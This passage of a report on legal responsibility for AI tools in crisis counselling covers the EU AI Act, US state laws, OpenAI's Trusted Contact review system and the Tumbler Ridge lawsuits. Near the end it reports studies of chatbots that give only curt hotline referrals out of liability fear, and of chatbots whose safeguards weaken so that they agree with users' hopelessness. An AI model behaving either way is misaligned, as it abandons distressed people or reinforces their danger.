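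Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The supplier can still dispute causation or blame the counselling service, so the law doesn't settle whether the software counts as a product or what role the professional plays.

### How the stated purpose decides what counts as a medical device

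Regulators examine some software, before or after it goes on sale, because it counts as a medical device. In Europe and the United States, whether software counts depends largely on what the manufacturer says it is for. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its label, instructions and advertising show that its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment.

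Suppose two suppliers sell almost identical programs for sorting patients' messages. One advertises that its program "detects suicide risk", and the other that its "helps busy teams organise their inbox". The first program is probably a medical device and the second may not be, although both could put the same patient at the back of the queue. Madeira and colleagues call this a grey zone, which also includes wellness apps and documentation assistants. They argue that courts and regulators should consider how people actually use a tool and how far they foreseeably rely on it.

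A 2016 US law removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, including software for administrative support and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating a disease. A summary tool sold only to reduce paperwork may therefore avoid FDA review, even though a summary that leaves out a suicide plan can be as dangerous as a wrong risk score.

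The same law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A neural network that gives only a suicide-risk score would probably not meet that condition. The exemption also depends on who uses the software, so on a strict reading the same tool could be exempt in a clinic but count as a medical device on a crisis line whose volunteers are not health professionals.

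If software is classed as a medical device, its supplier has testing and monitoring duties that can help a patient who later brings a claim. In Europe, a court may presume that a product was defective if its supplier broke a mandatory safety rule. In the US, device status can instead protect the supplier. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims, although most devices reach the market by easier routes that don't give the same protection.

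A harmless-sounding label doesn't remove software from the EU's product liability rules. If the second supplier knows that clinics use its inbox organiser to find suicidal patients, a court can treat that use as foreseeable.

### What the contract shifts

Under the EU directive, a supplier can't use its contract with a clinic to limit what it owes an injured patient. An American texter who never signed the contract usually isn't bound by it. But the contract can determine how much of the cost the service pays.

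OpenAI's terms of use for individuals matter in crisis work because some Crisis Text Line volunteers used ChatGPT on their own initiative. The version that took effect in December 2024 contains the usual clauses. Under a disclaimer, OpenAI provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise accurate output. Users must evaluate the output before relying on it or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. OpenAI's total liability is capped at the greater of $100 or the fees from the previous 12 months. Under an indemnity, a business or organisation that uses the service must cover OpenAI's costs from other people's claims about that use, as far as the law allows.

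If a small helpline paid $20 a month under such terms and had to pay a family $500,000, it could recover at most $240 from the supplier. The indemnity might also require the helpline to pay the supplier's legal costs if the family sued both. A service that buys a specialised tool would normally sign a different contract, and could try to negotiate a higher cap and an indemnity that protects it. Reed Smith also advises companies to specify who is responsible for safety updates and to secure access to the information they would need to defend a claim.

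If a contract requires counsellors to check every output, the service has to give them time to do it. Suppose a supplier advertises that its summary tool saves four minutes per conversation, but its contract requires the counsellor to compare each summary with the full chat, which takes five. The service can't comply with the contract and still save time. If it plans shifts around the advertised savings, the supplier can later point to the clause and blame a counsellor who never had time to follow it. Before signing, the service should time the check on real conversations and include it in the schedule.

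An indemnity from the supplier is also worth only what the supplier can pay. A promise to cover €5 million in claims offers little protection if it comes from a start-up with €200,000 in the bank and no insurance.

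## What do regulators and professional bodies already require?

Courts and contracts settle who pays after a missed crisis, while regulators and professional bodies can assign duties beforehand. Most of their rules on AI in mental health keep a human responsible, but few specify what that person must be given to do the job.

### Which crisis tools does the EU's AI Act cover?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. A tool can be classed as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs outside certification, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) covers software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets the order in which police, firefighters or medics are sent out, or triages emergency patients.

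The Act doesn't define an emergency call. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) suggest using the definition in EU telecoms law, which covers texts and video as well as calls. But under that law the message must go to an answering point run by a public authority or a state-recognised private organisation. A text line that belongs to a country's official emergency system would qualify, but one run by an independent charity might not.

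The draft's examples suggest wider coverage. One is a chatbot that judges the urgency of chats with "emergency mental health services", which the Commission considers high-risk because it directs the response and may misclassify people. Another is software that assesses emergency calls waiting in a queue and alerts a human to the life-threatening ones, which is nearly what a crisis line's triage tool does. The draft also lists software that detects signs of danger during a call. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest alerts would therefore be high-risk, and the model that Low and colleagues suggested for alerting supervisors during a chat might be too.

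A supplier can't avoid the high-risk class by arguing that a human makes the final decision, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, but never for a system that profiles people. Scoring a texter's risk of suicide from their messages probably counts as profiling.

Transcription falls outside point 5(d), even when the software picks out keywords, because it doesn't classify the call. Summary tools and drafting tools that don't rate risk probably fall outside it for the same reason.

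All this could still change. The European Commission published the draft in May 2026 and, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, invited comments until 23 July. No final version appears to have followed, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

### A deadline that moved

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, amendments postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some recent papers still give the old date, including one by Madeira and colleagues published in October.

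Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A supplier that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Suppliers therefore still have no official standard for how much human oversight is enough.

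A triage tool that counts as a medical device has eight months longer to comply than the same tool sold for another purpose, although device law already regulates it. Tools already on the market when the rules take effect don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, though tools meant for public authorities have their own deadline. A charity could therefore buy a triage tool in November 2027 and use it for years without it having to comply, as long as the supplier doesn't change its design significantly. Word lists get worse with age, so this gives suppliers a reason not to update the tools that most need it.

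### What supplier and service will owe

Once the rules apply, the supplier must design a high-risk tool so that people can oversee it. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the tool can and can't do and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override or ignore it, and stop the system, according to *Human Oversight*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP.

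For a triage tool, the first of these should mean that the supplier tells the service how many crises the tool misses and for whom. A counsellor who knows that the tool misses one crisis in seven will read a low score differently from a counsellor who has seen only the marketing. The duty on over-reliance looks weaker, because a supplier might try to meet it with an on-screen warning, which doesn't by itself help people find mistakes.

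It is hard to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses human oversight as its key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle. An inspector can confirm that a training course exists and that the screen has an override button. But to learn whether counsellors would notice that a summary had left out a client's suicide plan, someone has to test them with summaries that omit one.

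The service has duties of its own. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets them out, and the main ones for crisis work are to:

- follow the supplier's instructions for use
- give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support"
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the tool, and suspend it if it may endanger people's health or safety
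- report serious incidents immediately, first to the supplier and then to the authorities
- tell people when the tool helps to make decisions about them

The last duty matters because texters and their families often don't know that any software was involved.

Article 26 requires that supervisors have "support" but doesn't mention time. Suppose a Belgian text line in 2028 puts one supervisor in charge of its triage tool. She is trained and may reorder the queue at any time, but she is also watching 12 conversations and never looks at the queue. If "support" includes time, the line has broken Article 26. A family would say that it must include time, since nobody can oversee a queue they have no time to read. The line could reply that the same article preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. No court has yet had reason to decide this.

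The reporting duty also has a gap, because it applies once the service has identified a serious incident, and a service that never checks its unflagged messages will identify few. The monitoring duty should prevent this, but that duty depends on the supplier's instructions. If these don't mention sampling unflagged messages, the service may not think to do it.

Instructions can also be used against the person who was supposed to follow them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions. Specialists told IAPP that oversight isn't a complete safeguard and depends on the overseer's knowledge, training and authority. A counsellor who skipped a check because the shift was full could face the same difficulty as one whose service signed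 an unrealistic contract.

### When a helpline builds its own tool

Some services will take on the supplier's duties as well. Suppose a helpline instructs a general-purpose language model to rate suicide risk and connects it to the queue. Under the amended Act, copied in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a helpline that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its legal provider. The helpline must then run a quality management system, write the technical documentation and put the tool through a formal assessment before using it.

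The company that made the original system must normally help by sharing documentation and known ways the system fails, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. A one-sentence exclusion could therefore leave a small charity having to document a model whose training data it has never seen. The charity might do better to buy a finished tool or sort the queue by hand.

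Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must also assess a tool's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who could be harmed, how humans will oversee the tool and how people can complain, and send the results to the regulator. A government-funded crisis line might well count as providing a public service. The assessment could prompt it to check whether the tool misses more crises among speakers of a minority dialect, which services seldom seem to do. But the duty covers only tools in Annex III, so it does not apply to a tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

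### Italy leaves the decision to doctors

Italy legislated before the European deadline. Its Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, treats AI in healthcare as support for prevention, diagnosis and treatment. Article 7 always leaves the decision to medical practitioners. Patients have a right to know when a clinician is using AI, and health providers must use reliable systems that are regularly checked and updated. Another article limits AI in the professions generally to a supporting role and requires professionals to tell clients in plain language about the AI they use.

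A psychiatrist who reads a score and then chooses whether to admit a patient has clearly made the final decision. But if a tool puts a patient's message at the bottom of a list and nobody opens it until morning, no doctor has made a decision, and the law can be read as either forbidding such a tool or not covering it. The law also does not specify what happens when the human on duty is a psychologist or a volunteer instead of a physician.

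Many Italian psychiatrists already practise defensively. Reminding them that every decision is theirs, without adding staff or information, could make that worse.

### What Illinois permits

No US federal law sets comparable duties for AI in therapy, but several states have acted. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, passed in 2025, lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support", such as preparing therapy notes. The Act allows either use only if the professional "maintains full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use".

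In Illinois, AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, talk to clients therapeutically or detect "emotions or mental states". It may not produce treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them. Anyone who breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation. The state licensing department (IDFPR, 2025) investigates complaints and receives the fines, so none of the money goes to a bereaved family.

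The rules under this law differ greatly for the three kinds of crisis tool. A clinic may use a summary tool, but if the tool records or transcribes the session, the clinic must first explain the AI in writing and get the client's written consent. Ticking a box to accept general terms of use isn't enough. A clinic can manage this before a scheduled appointment, but it is hard to imagine doing it at the start of a conversation with someone who may be in danger.

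The Act can be read as either prohibiting or allowing AI tools that draft replies for counsellors. It counts offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress as therapeutic communication, which supplementary support can't involve. A tool that drafts a sympathetic reply therefore seems to fall outside the permitted uses, even if a counsellor rewrites every word. But a clinic could argue that a draft is a kind of therapeutic recommendation, which AI may generate as long as a professional approves it.

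A triage tool may be illegal in Illinois. Suicidal intent is surely a mental state, and the state's ban on using AI to detect mental states has no exception for cases where a human checks the result. A clinic that ran a tool like Cerebral's message detector could argue that the software only spots urgent wording. If that argument failed, the clinic would have to go back to reading messages in the order they arrived. This would remove the risk of a wrong score, but it would also remove the benefit of a correct one and bring back long waits.

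### Does the Illinois law apply to volunteers?

The Act exempts peer support, which it defines as help from people with "lived experience of mental health conditions or recovery from substance use" that involves no clinical intervention. It doesn't mention crisis lines. Only some volunteers have that experience, and a counsellor who works through a texter's suicidal thoughts, plan and means may be doing what a court would call clinical work.

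If the exemption doesn't apply, a literal reading of the Act would make a volunteer crisis line unlawful in Illinois, with or without AI. The Act defines therapy as any service that diagnoses, treats or improves someone's mental health, and only licensed professionals may provide it. Legislators can hardly have intended to ban volunteer crisis lines, since the Act's stated purpose includes respect for community-based support. A court would more likely decide that crisis lines don't provide therapy. But then none of the Act's limits on AI would protect the people who text them, and a volunteer could use a drafting tool that a licensed social worker could not.

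The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits on how licensed professionals use AI don't appear to apply to psychiatrists, who treat some of the patients at highest risk.

### Nevada, Utah and California

Nevada's stricter Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, bars mental health providers from using AI in providing care directly to a patient. They may use it for administrative work, including organising session notes, but must independently review its output for accuracy. This requirement is better than a bare statement of responsibility because it tells clinicians what to do, but it doesn't oblige employers to schedule time for the review.

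Utah's House Bill 452 regulates chatbots that people might mistake for a therapist. It excludes software that only analyses what someone writes in order to connect them with a human therapist, which is part of what a triage tool does. The supplier of a covered chatbot has a defence in some enforcement cases if it has written a detailed safety policy and filed it with the state.

Since January 2025, California has required clinics that send patients clinical messages written by generative AI to say so and explain how to reach a human. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. This gives clinics an incentive to have every draft reviewed, but patients may then never learn that software wrote the message. The law sets no minimum for the review, so a clinic can leave out the notice even if a nurse spends only 30 seconds on each draft.

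A later California law requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The law will send more people to crisis lines, but it does not regulate the software those lines use.

### What professional bodies tell their members

Professional bodies can act faster than legislatures, and a court may look at their guidance when deciding what a competent professional would have done. The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance on AI for psychologists in health services says that AI should add to human judgement and that psychologists remain responsible for final decisions. It also tells psychologists to examine the evidence for a tool, watch for bias and explain the tool's use to patients.

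This advice is sensible for a psychologist who chooses their own software, but much less useful to one whose hospital has bought a risk model and built it into the patient record. That psychologist can follow the guidance only by persuading the hospital or the supplier to hand over the test results. Van Zyl also reports that most psychologists have a limited understanding of how AI tools work and have learned about them mainly from the media and advertising, not systematic training.

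The *Ethical Framework* of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy predates the current AI tools, but one of its commitments is relevant to them. Members promise to tell clients promptly about anything important that has gone wrong and puts them at risk of harm, even if the client hasn't noticed. If a summary tool omits a suicide plan and a colleague catches the mistake the next day, the counsellor should tell the client. The commitment doesn't depend on proving whose fault the mistake was, so the counsellor can keep it without first settling that question with the supplier.

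### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

The table compares what the main rules leave with the human and what they provide in return.

| Rule | Left with the human | Time to check | Information about the tool | Protection if the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Oversight, with power to override | Only if "support" includes it | Yes | No, but supplier and service have their own duties |
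| Italy, Law 132/2025 | The medical decision | No | No, but someone must check the tool regularly | No |
| Illinois, 2025 act | "Full responsibility" | No | No | No |
| Nevada, Assembly Bill 406 | Review of accuracy | No | No | No |
| American Psychological Association, 2025 | The final decision | No | Psychologists should look for it | No |

There is a good case for keeping a human responsible. A patient who has had bad care knows whom to ask about it, and doesn't have to work out which company trained the model. The clinician can't blame the computer. A counsellor can also question the client further, so it is reasonable to expect them to do so. The rule is also simple enough that it can still apply when the technology changes. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported that state's law as a win for "public protection and professional integrity", in a statement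 that IDFPR published.

A clear rule that makes the clinician responsible needn't excuse anyone else. Illinois requires clinicians to take full responsibility as a condition of using AI, but it doesn't say they must pay all the damages, so a family there could still bring a product liability claim against the supplier. Jurors already tend to blame the nearest human, though, and the supplier's lawyers would read them the words "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs".

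The objection to this pattern is that it assumes a level of attention that people on a busy shift rarely have. Van Zyl describes how monitoring an AI's output and verifying its suggestions while listening to a client overloads psychologists' attention. Making the physicians in Biro's simulation fully responsible by law would not have helped them see the planted errors. Madeira and colleagues describe the result as a mismatch in which the human remains liable while the software gains more influence over what the human thinks.

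The problem is clearest in Illinois, where "all outputs" includes those the clinician never sees. A therapist can fairly answer for a note they signed, but it is harder to see how they could answer for software that a clinic manager installed to sort the inbox, unless they had a real chance to refuse it. Taken literally, the statute makes the therapist a liability sink, meaning someone who is held liable for a system they have little control over.

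The European approach is better in this respect. It gives the supplier and the service duties they can't escape by blaming the counsellor, and it requires the service to give its overseers authority as well as training. But it starts late, the word "support" is vague, and it is unclear which crisis lines it covers. A service that wanted to act sooner could voluntarily adopt the useful parts of Article 26 and put in writing how many minutes of each shift are set aside for checking.

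Anonymous text lines staffed by volunteers can fall outside nearly every rule described here. Their texts may not count as emergency calls under EU law. Illinois may exempt their work as peer support, and Nevada's limits apply to mental health providers, which may not include volunteers. Volunteers who belong to no professional association also have no guidance from one, which can leave only the line's own policy. If that policy only makes volunteers responsible for what they send, the people with the least training take on the same responsibility as a psychiatrist, with no professional body to advise them and perhaps no idea how often the software is wrong.

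## Who answers when an AI company's own staff review its crisis alerts?

When a person confides in a consumer chatbot, no counsellor takes part in the conversation. An employee may read it if the company's software flags it, but that employee has never met the user and does not join the chat. The company builds the chatbot, runs the triage tool and employs the reviewers, so it is both the supplier and the service, which ought to make it easier to decide who answers for a missed crisis. However, OpenAI argues in court that the law did not require it to tell the police what its reviewers had read.

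### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's system for suicide risk is optional. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published in May, describes these steps:

1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept.
2. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger.
3. If the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start talking to them.
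4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message with the general reason for concern and a request to check in. It includes no details or transcript of the chat.

ChatGPT tells the user about a flag before any human reads the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user who gets no notice can assume that nobody will review the conversation. Crisis lines usually tell texters in their queues less than this. The notice may also prompt some people to stop writing or switch to another chatbot. The trusted contact doesn't get this information, and can't tell from silence whether the user is well or the software missed something.

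An hour is far longer than Cerebral or Crisis Text Line reported taking to reach most people at high risk. After OpenAI's review, the contact still has to notice the message and reach the user.

The contact also knows very little, because they will speak to the user without having read any of the conversation. The reviewer who has read it won't speak to the user. OpenAI leaves the chat out of the alert to protect privacy, and many people would surely refuse to enrol if their sister might receive a transcript. But a sister who gets a vague alert and hears "I'm fine" on the phone has little reason to press further.

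### What OpenAI promises, and to whom

OpenAI tells users on the help page that the feature doesn't provide an emergency response or replace professional care, and warns them not to rely on it alone. In the sample alert, it tells the contact that they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe. Both statements are reasonable, since a friend is not a clinician and an alert delayed by an hour is not an emergency response. But together they mean that nobody has promised to keep the user safe. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, the contact never learns about it.

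OpenAI acknowledges that no system is perfect, but neither page gives an error rate. Outsiders would need to know how many crises the software misses, how many flags the reviewers reject and how often they meet the one-hour target. The May announcement refers to self-harm throughout, while the current help page refers to suicide. OpenAI may have narrowed what it looks for or only changed the wording.

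The reviewers' workload could matter as much as their training. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them had a trusted contact and the software flagged each of them once, reviewers would receive 12,000 conversations a week. At ten minutes each, that is 2,000 hours of reading, or full-time work for 50 people. The real number of flags could be far lower, but a "small team" could fall behind if many people enrolled.

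Enrolment is an obstacle because the user has to find the setting, choose someone and get them to accept before a crisis happens. The feature is also unavailable in shared workspaces, so a student who talks to ChatGPT through a university account can't use it there.

For people who haven't enrolled, the main response is a referral. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, compared the published policies of six AI companies for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies. They knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to human support. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, though it allowed referrals when its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

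### A flag, a review and a shooting

The most fully disputed case of an AI company's review concerns violence against others, not suicide or counselling. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

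Much of what happened inside OpenAI before the shooting is undisputed. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described it in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the attacker's account. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but told no one outside the company, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". The attacker later opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

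The survivors and OpenAI disagree about who made the decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the survivors' allegation that an internal safety team recommended a referral and company leaders vetoed it. In their complaints, the survivors allege that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, and that OpenAI put its reputation first. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. In the remarks quoted, Kwon did not address whether anyone else had overruled the team.

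British Columbia's government sued in September and also alleges that leaders rejected a staff recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. By then, the victims and their families had brought 37 claims, as Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports.

If the survivors are right, the software and the reviewers both recognised the danger, and the failure lay with whoever had the authority to overrule them. If OpenAI is right, the reviewers applied the rule they had been given, and the people who wrote it should be criticised. In both accounts, most of the blame belongs to people other than the employee who read the chats, though a public told only that "staff reviewed the account" might well blame that employee first.

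The reviewers' task was also harder than a counsellor's in one respect, because they could not ask the user questions and had only what she had chosen to type to a machine.

### The threshold for calling the police

OpenAI's rule was to involve the police only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, as Osman reported for the Canadian news site The Logic. The best argument for such a high threshold is that attacks are rare. Suppose the software flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five belong to people who will attack someone. If the company refers all 10,000, the police investigate 9,995 people who will not attack anyone, including novelists and angry teenagers. If it refers only the 100 most alarming accounts, and those include two of the five, it misses three attackers. OpenAI had to choose between those outcomes in June 2025.

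OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary explains that someone may be dangerous without mentioning a target, means or time, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

The date of this change matters because, if the new criteria took effect before 10 February, OpenAI had on file an account that met them and could have gone back to it. O'Leary wrote in late February that the work with experts had begun "several months ago", so the criteria may have been in place before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when they took effect and got no answer. The minister, Evan Solomon, later said the company would recheck old flags against the new criteria. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to the technology news site BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

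The date could matter in court too. American federal courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by pointing to safety improvements a company made after the injury, because allowing this would discourage improvements. The rule doesn't cover changes made before the injury.

Until the lawsuits, OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it and decided how much to disclose about the result. After meeting the company, Solomon said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia's attorney general has said the company refused to give the province the chat history. On 3 December a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations quoted in the lawsuits sealed,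 allowing only narrow redactions. The parties still have to settle what happens to the complete logs.

### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI first argued that any case belongs in British Columbia, according to Proctor's September report, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It has also asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had no duty to warn. A fuller text of that second motion became public on 7 December, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). No ruling on that motion had appeared by 8 December.

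OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", which *Tarasoff* established in California for cases where a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The comparison partly favours OpenAI, because a therapist knows the patient, has clinical training and chose to treat them. But the duty also rests on what the therapist knows, and OpenAI's reviewers knew something about this user that perhaps nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew.

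OpenAI also defends ChatGPT, saying it refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a summary of the filings and press reports. OpenAI accuses the claimants of quoting her conversations selectively. The figures are good evidence that the chatbot often declined to help. They help OpenAI less on whether it had warning, because so many refusals also suggest that the software kept detecting something wrong. But refusals are automatic, so they don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew of them.

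In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI staff had reviewed the account.

### Suits over suicide

Families who sue chatbot makers over a suicide mostly rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. They argue that the company designed the chatbot to agree with users and keep them talking, let its safeguards weaken in long conversations, or failed to warn users and parents. Some add claims under consumer protection law.

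The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They allege that its moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but that no human acted on any of the flags. This is almost the reverse of the allegation in the Tumbler Ridge complaints. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use.

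A federal court in Florida issued an important early ruling in May 2025 in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The judge let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also let her negligence claim proceed, accepting that releasing the app could have created a foreseeable risk, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the claims reached a jury. Companies are still raising the free speech defence, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the claimant in the Florida State University case disputes it.

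The ruling deals more with a company's duty to design its chatbot carefully than with what the company must do once a reviewer has read an alarming conversation. A company could have a duty to design carefully without having a duty to act on what its reviewers read.

### Does reading the alerts create a duty?

A company with no general duty to protect strangers can still take on a duty by stepping in, as a crisis line may when it starts to help a texter. In American law, this usually applies if the company's carelessness increases the danger or if people relied on the company to do the task.

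This rule fits Trusted Contact fairly well. Suppose a man's sister phones him every night, then cuts back to once a week because she expects an alert if he is in danger. The software flags him, a reviewer closes the case after ten seconds, and he comes to serious harm. Her reliance on the review left him with less protection than before. OpenAI would point to its warning not to depend on the feature alone. A court might accept that, or might think that a company can't advertise an extra layer of support and then deny responsibility to people who rely on it.

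The victims in Tumbler Ridge have a weaker case under this rule, because they didn't know OpenAI was reviewing anything and so could not have relied on it. The review also didn't obviously make them less safe. They need another basis for a duty, such as what the company knew or what its chatbot contributed.

Courts have sometimes held that knowledge can create a duty where none existed. In *Nguyen v. MIT* (2018), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a university has a limited duty to try to prevent a student's suicide if it actually knows of a recent attempt or of the student's stated plans or intentions. MIT won because it had no such knowledge, and the court did not expect staff without clinical training to detect hidden risk. The ruling may not apply to AI companies, because a chatbot user isn't a student in a university's care. If a court did extend it to them, the duty could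 begin when a reviewer read a user's suicide plan.

That would give companies a reason not to employ reviewers. Internet companies faced a similar problem in the 1990s. One American court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter on its service, largely because it didn't check what it carried. Another treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened its message boards. Companies were therefore safer if they screened nothing. Congress removed this penalty for screening in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that carry or remove other people's content. Section 230 probably offers much less protection for replies that a company's own chatbot writes.

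A company also takes a legal risk if it has nobody review its alerts. Negligence covers what a company should have known, and a court may ask why it didn't use a precaution that its competitors had. The Raine family's claim suggests that a company can't easily plead ignorance if its software records risk scores. Without reviewers, the company would have a record of the flags but nobody who could explain why it ignored them.

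The more likely effect is on how companies review alerts. A company worried that knowing about a crisis would make it liable could fully automate detection, so that a flag triggers a banner and no employee sees the chat. Or it could refer every doubtful case to the police, as a frightened counsellor might. To avoid rewarding companies for having no reviewers, courts would have to judge them by what reasonable reviewers would have found.

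### Do chatbots refer people away too fast?

Fear of liability can also shape what the chatbot says. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some companies protect themselves by designing chatbots that refuse to do more in a crisis than give a standard hotline referral. To a teenager who has just described their distress for the first time, that can feel like rejection. It may also make people less willing to ask again if they can't afford the help on offer or have had bad experiences with it.

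The paper proposes that chatbots act more like teachers and religious leaders who learn to spot a crisis. The chatbots would ask directly about the danger, stay in the conversation and help the person choose a next step, while making clear that trained humans are more reliable. The paper also suggests legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines. This would benefit Microsoft, which employed seven of the 14 authors during at least part of the work.

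Some tests support the claim about behaviour. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study of six leading chatbots by Santos and colleagues, in which few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. In another study, by Judd and colleagues, an open model became less likely to invite further conversation as the signs of suicide risk increased. The models have changed since, and neither study shows that lawyers caused this behaviour. Companies also have another reason for caution. Safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations, so a chatbot that keeps talking to help someone may end up agreeing with their hopelessness.

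The incentive is still plausible. The suicide suits largely concern chatbots that kept talking. If someone closes the window after a curt referral and dies that night, the family would find it much harder to win a lawsuit, because the log shows that the company's chatbot gave the right crisis line number. A developer who thinks only about lawsuits will therefore prefer the early referral even when a longer conversation would be safer for the user.

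The referral also moves the work to someone else. A person whom ChatGPT sends to 988 may wait several minutes for a reply to a text, and must then explain everything again to a counsellor who hasn't seen the earlier conversation. The alternative is what clinicians call a warm handoff, in which the first helper connects the person directly to the next. Participants at a March 2026 workshop that Partnership on AI held in OpenAI's New York offices described this handoff as a core problem that AI companies have largely not solved.

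## Which rules for dividing responsibility have been proposed?

Lawyers, doctors and ethicists have proposed several general rules for deciding who answers when a human and an AI tool make a mistake together. Most of them had hospitals in mind, where a named doctor treats a named patient, and a rule that works there may fail on a text line. Steigerwald and colleagues point out that different uses of AI in counselling distribute responsibilities differently, so a rule may also suit one tool and not another. Three invented cases make the rules easier to compare:

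- *Case A*: A man texts a crisis line. His wording is unusual, so the triage tool ranks his message low, and he waits two hours.
- *Case B*: A woman tells a clinic's counsellor that she has a plan to end her life. The summary tool leaves the plan out, and the counsellor approves the summary. The next clinician reads only the summary and sends her home.
- *Case C*: A counsellor with three chats open dismisses a correct alert about one of the texters.

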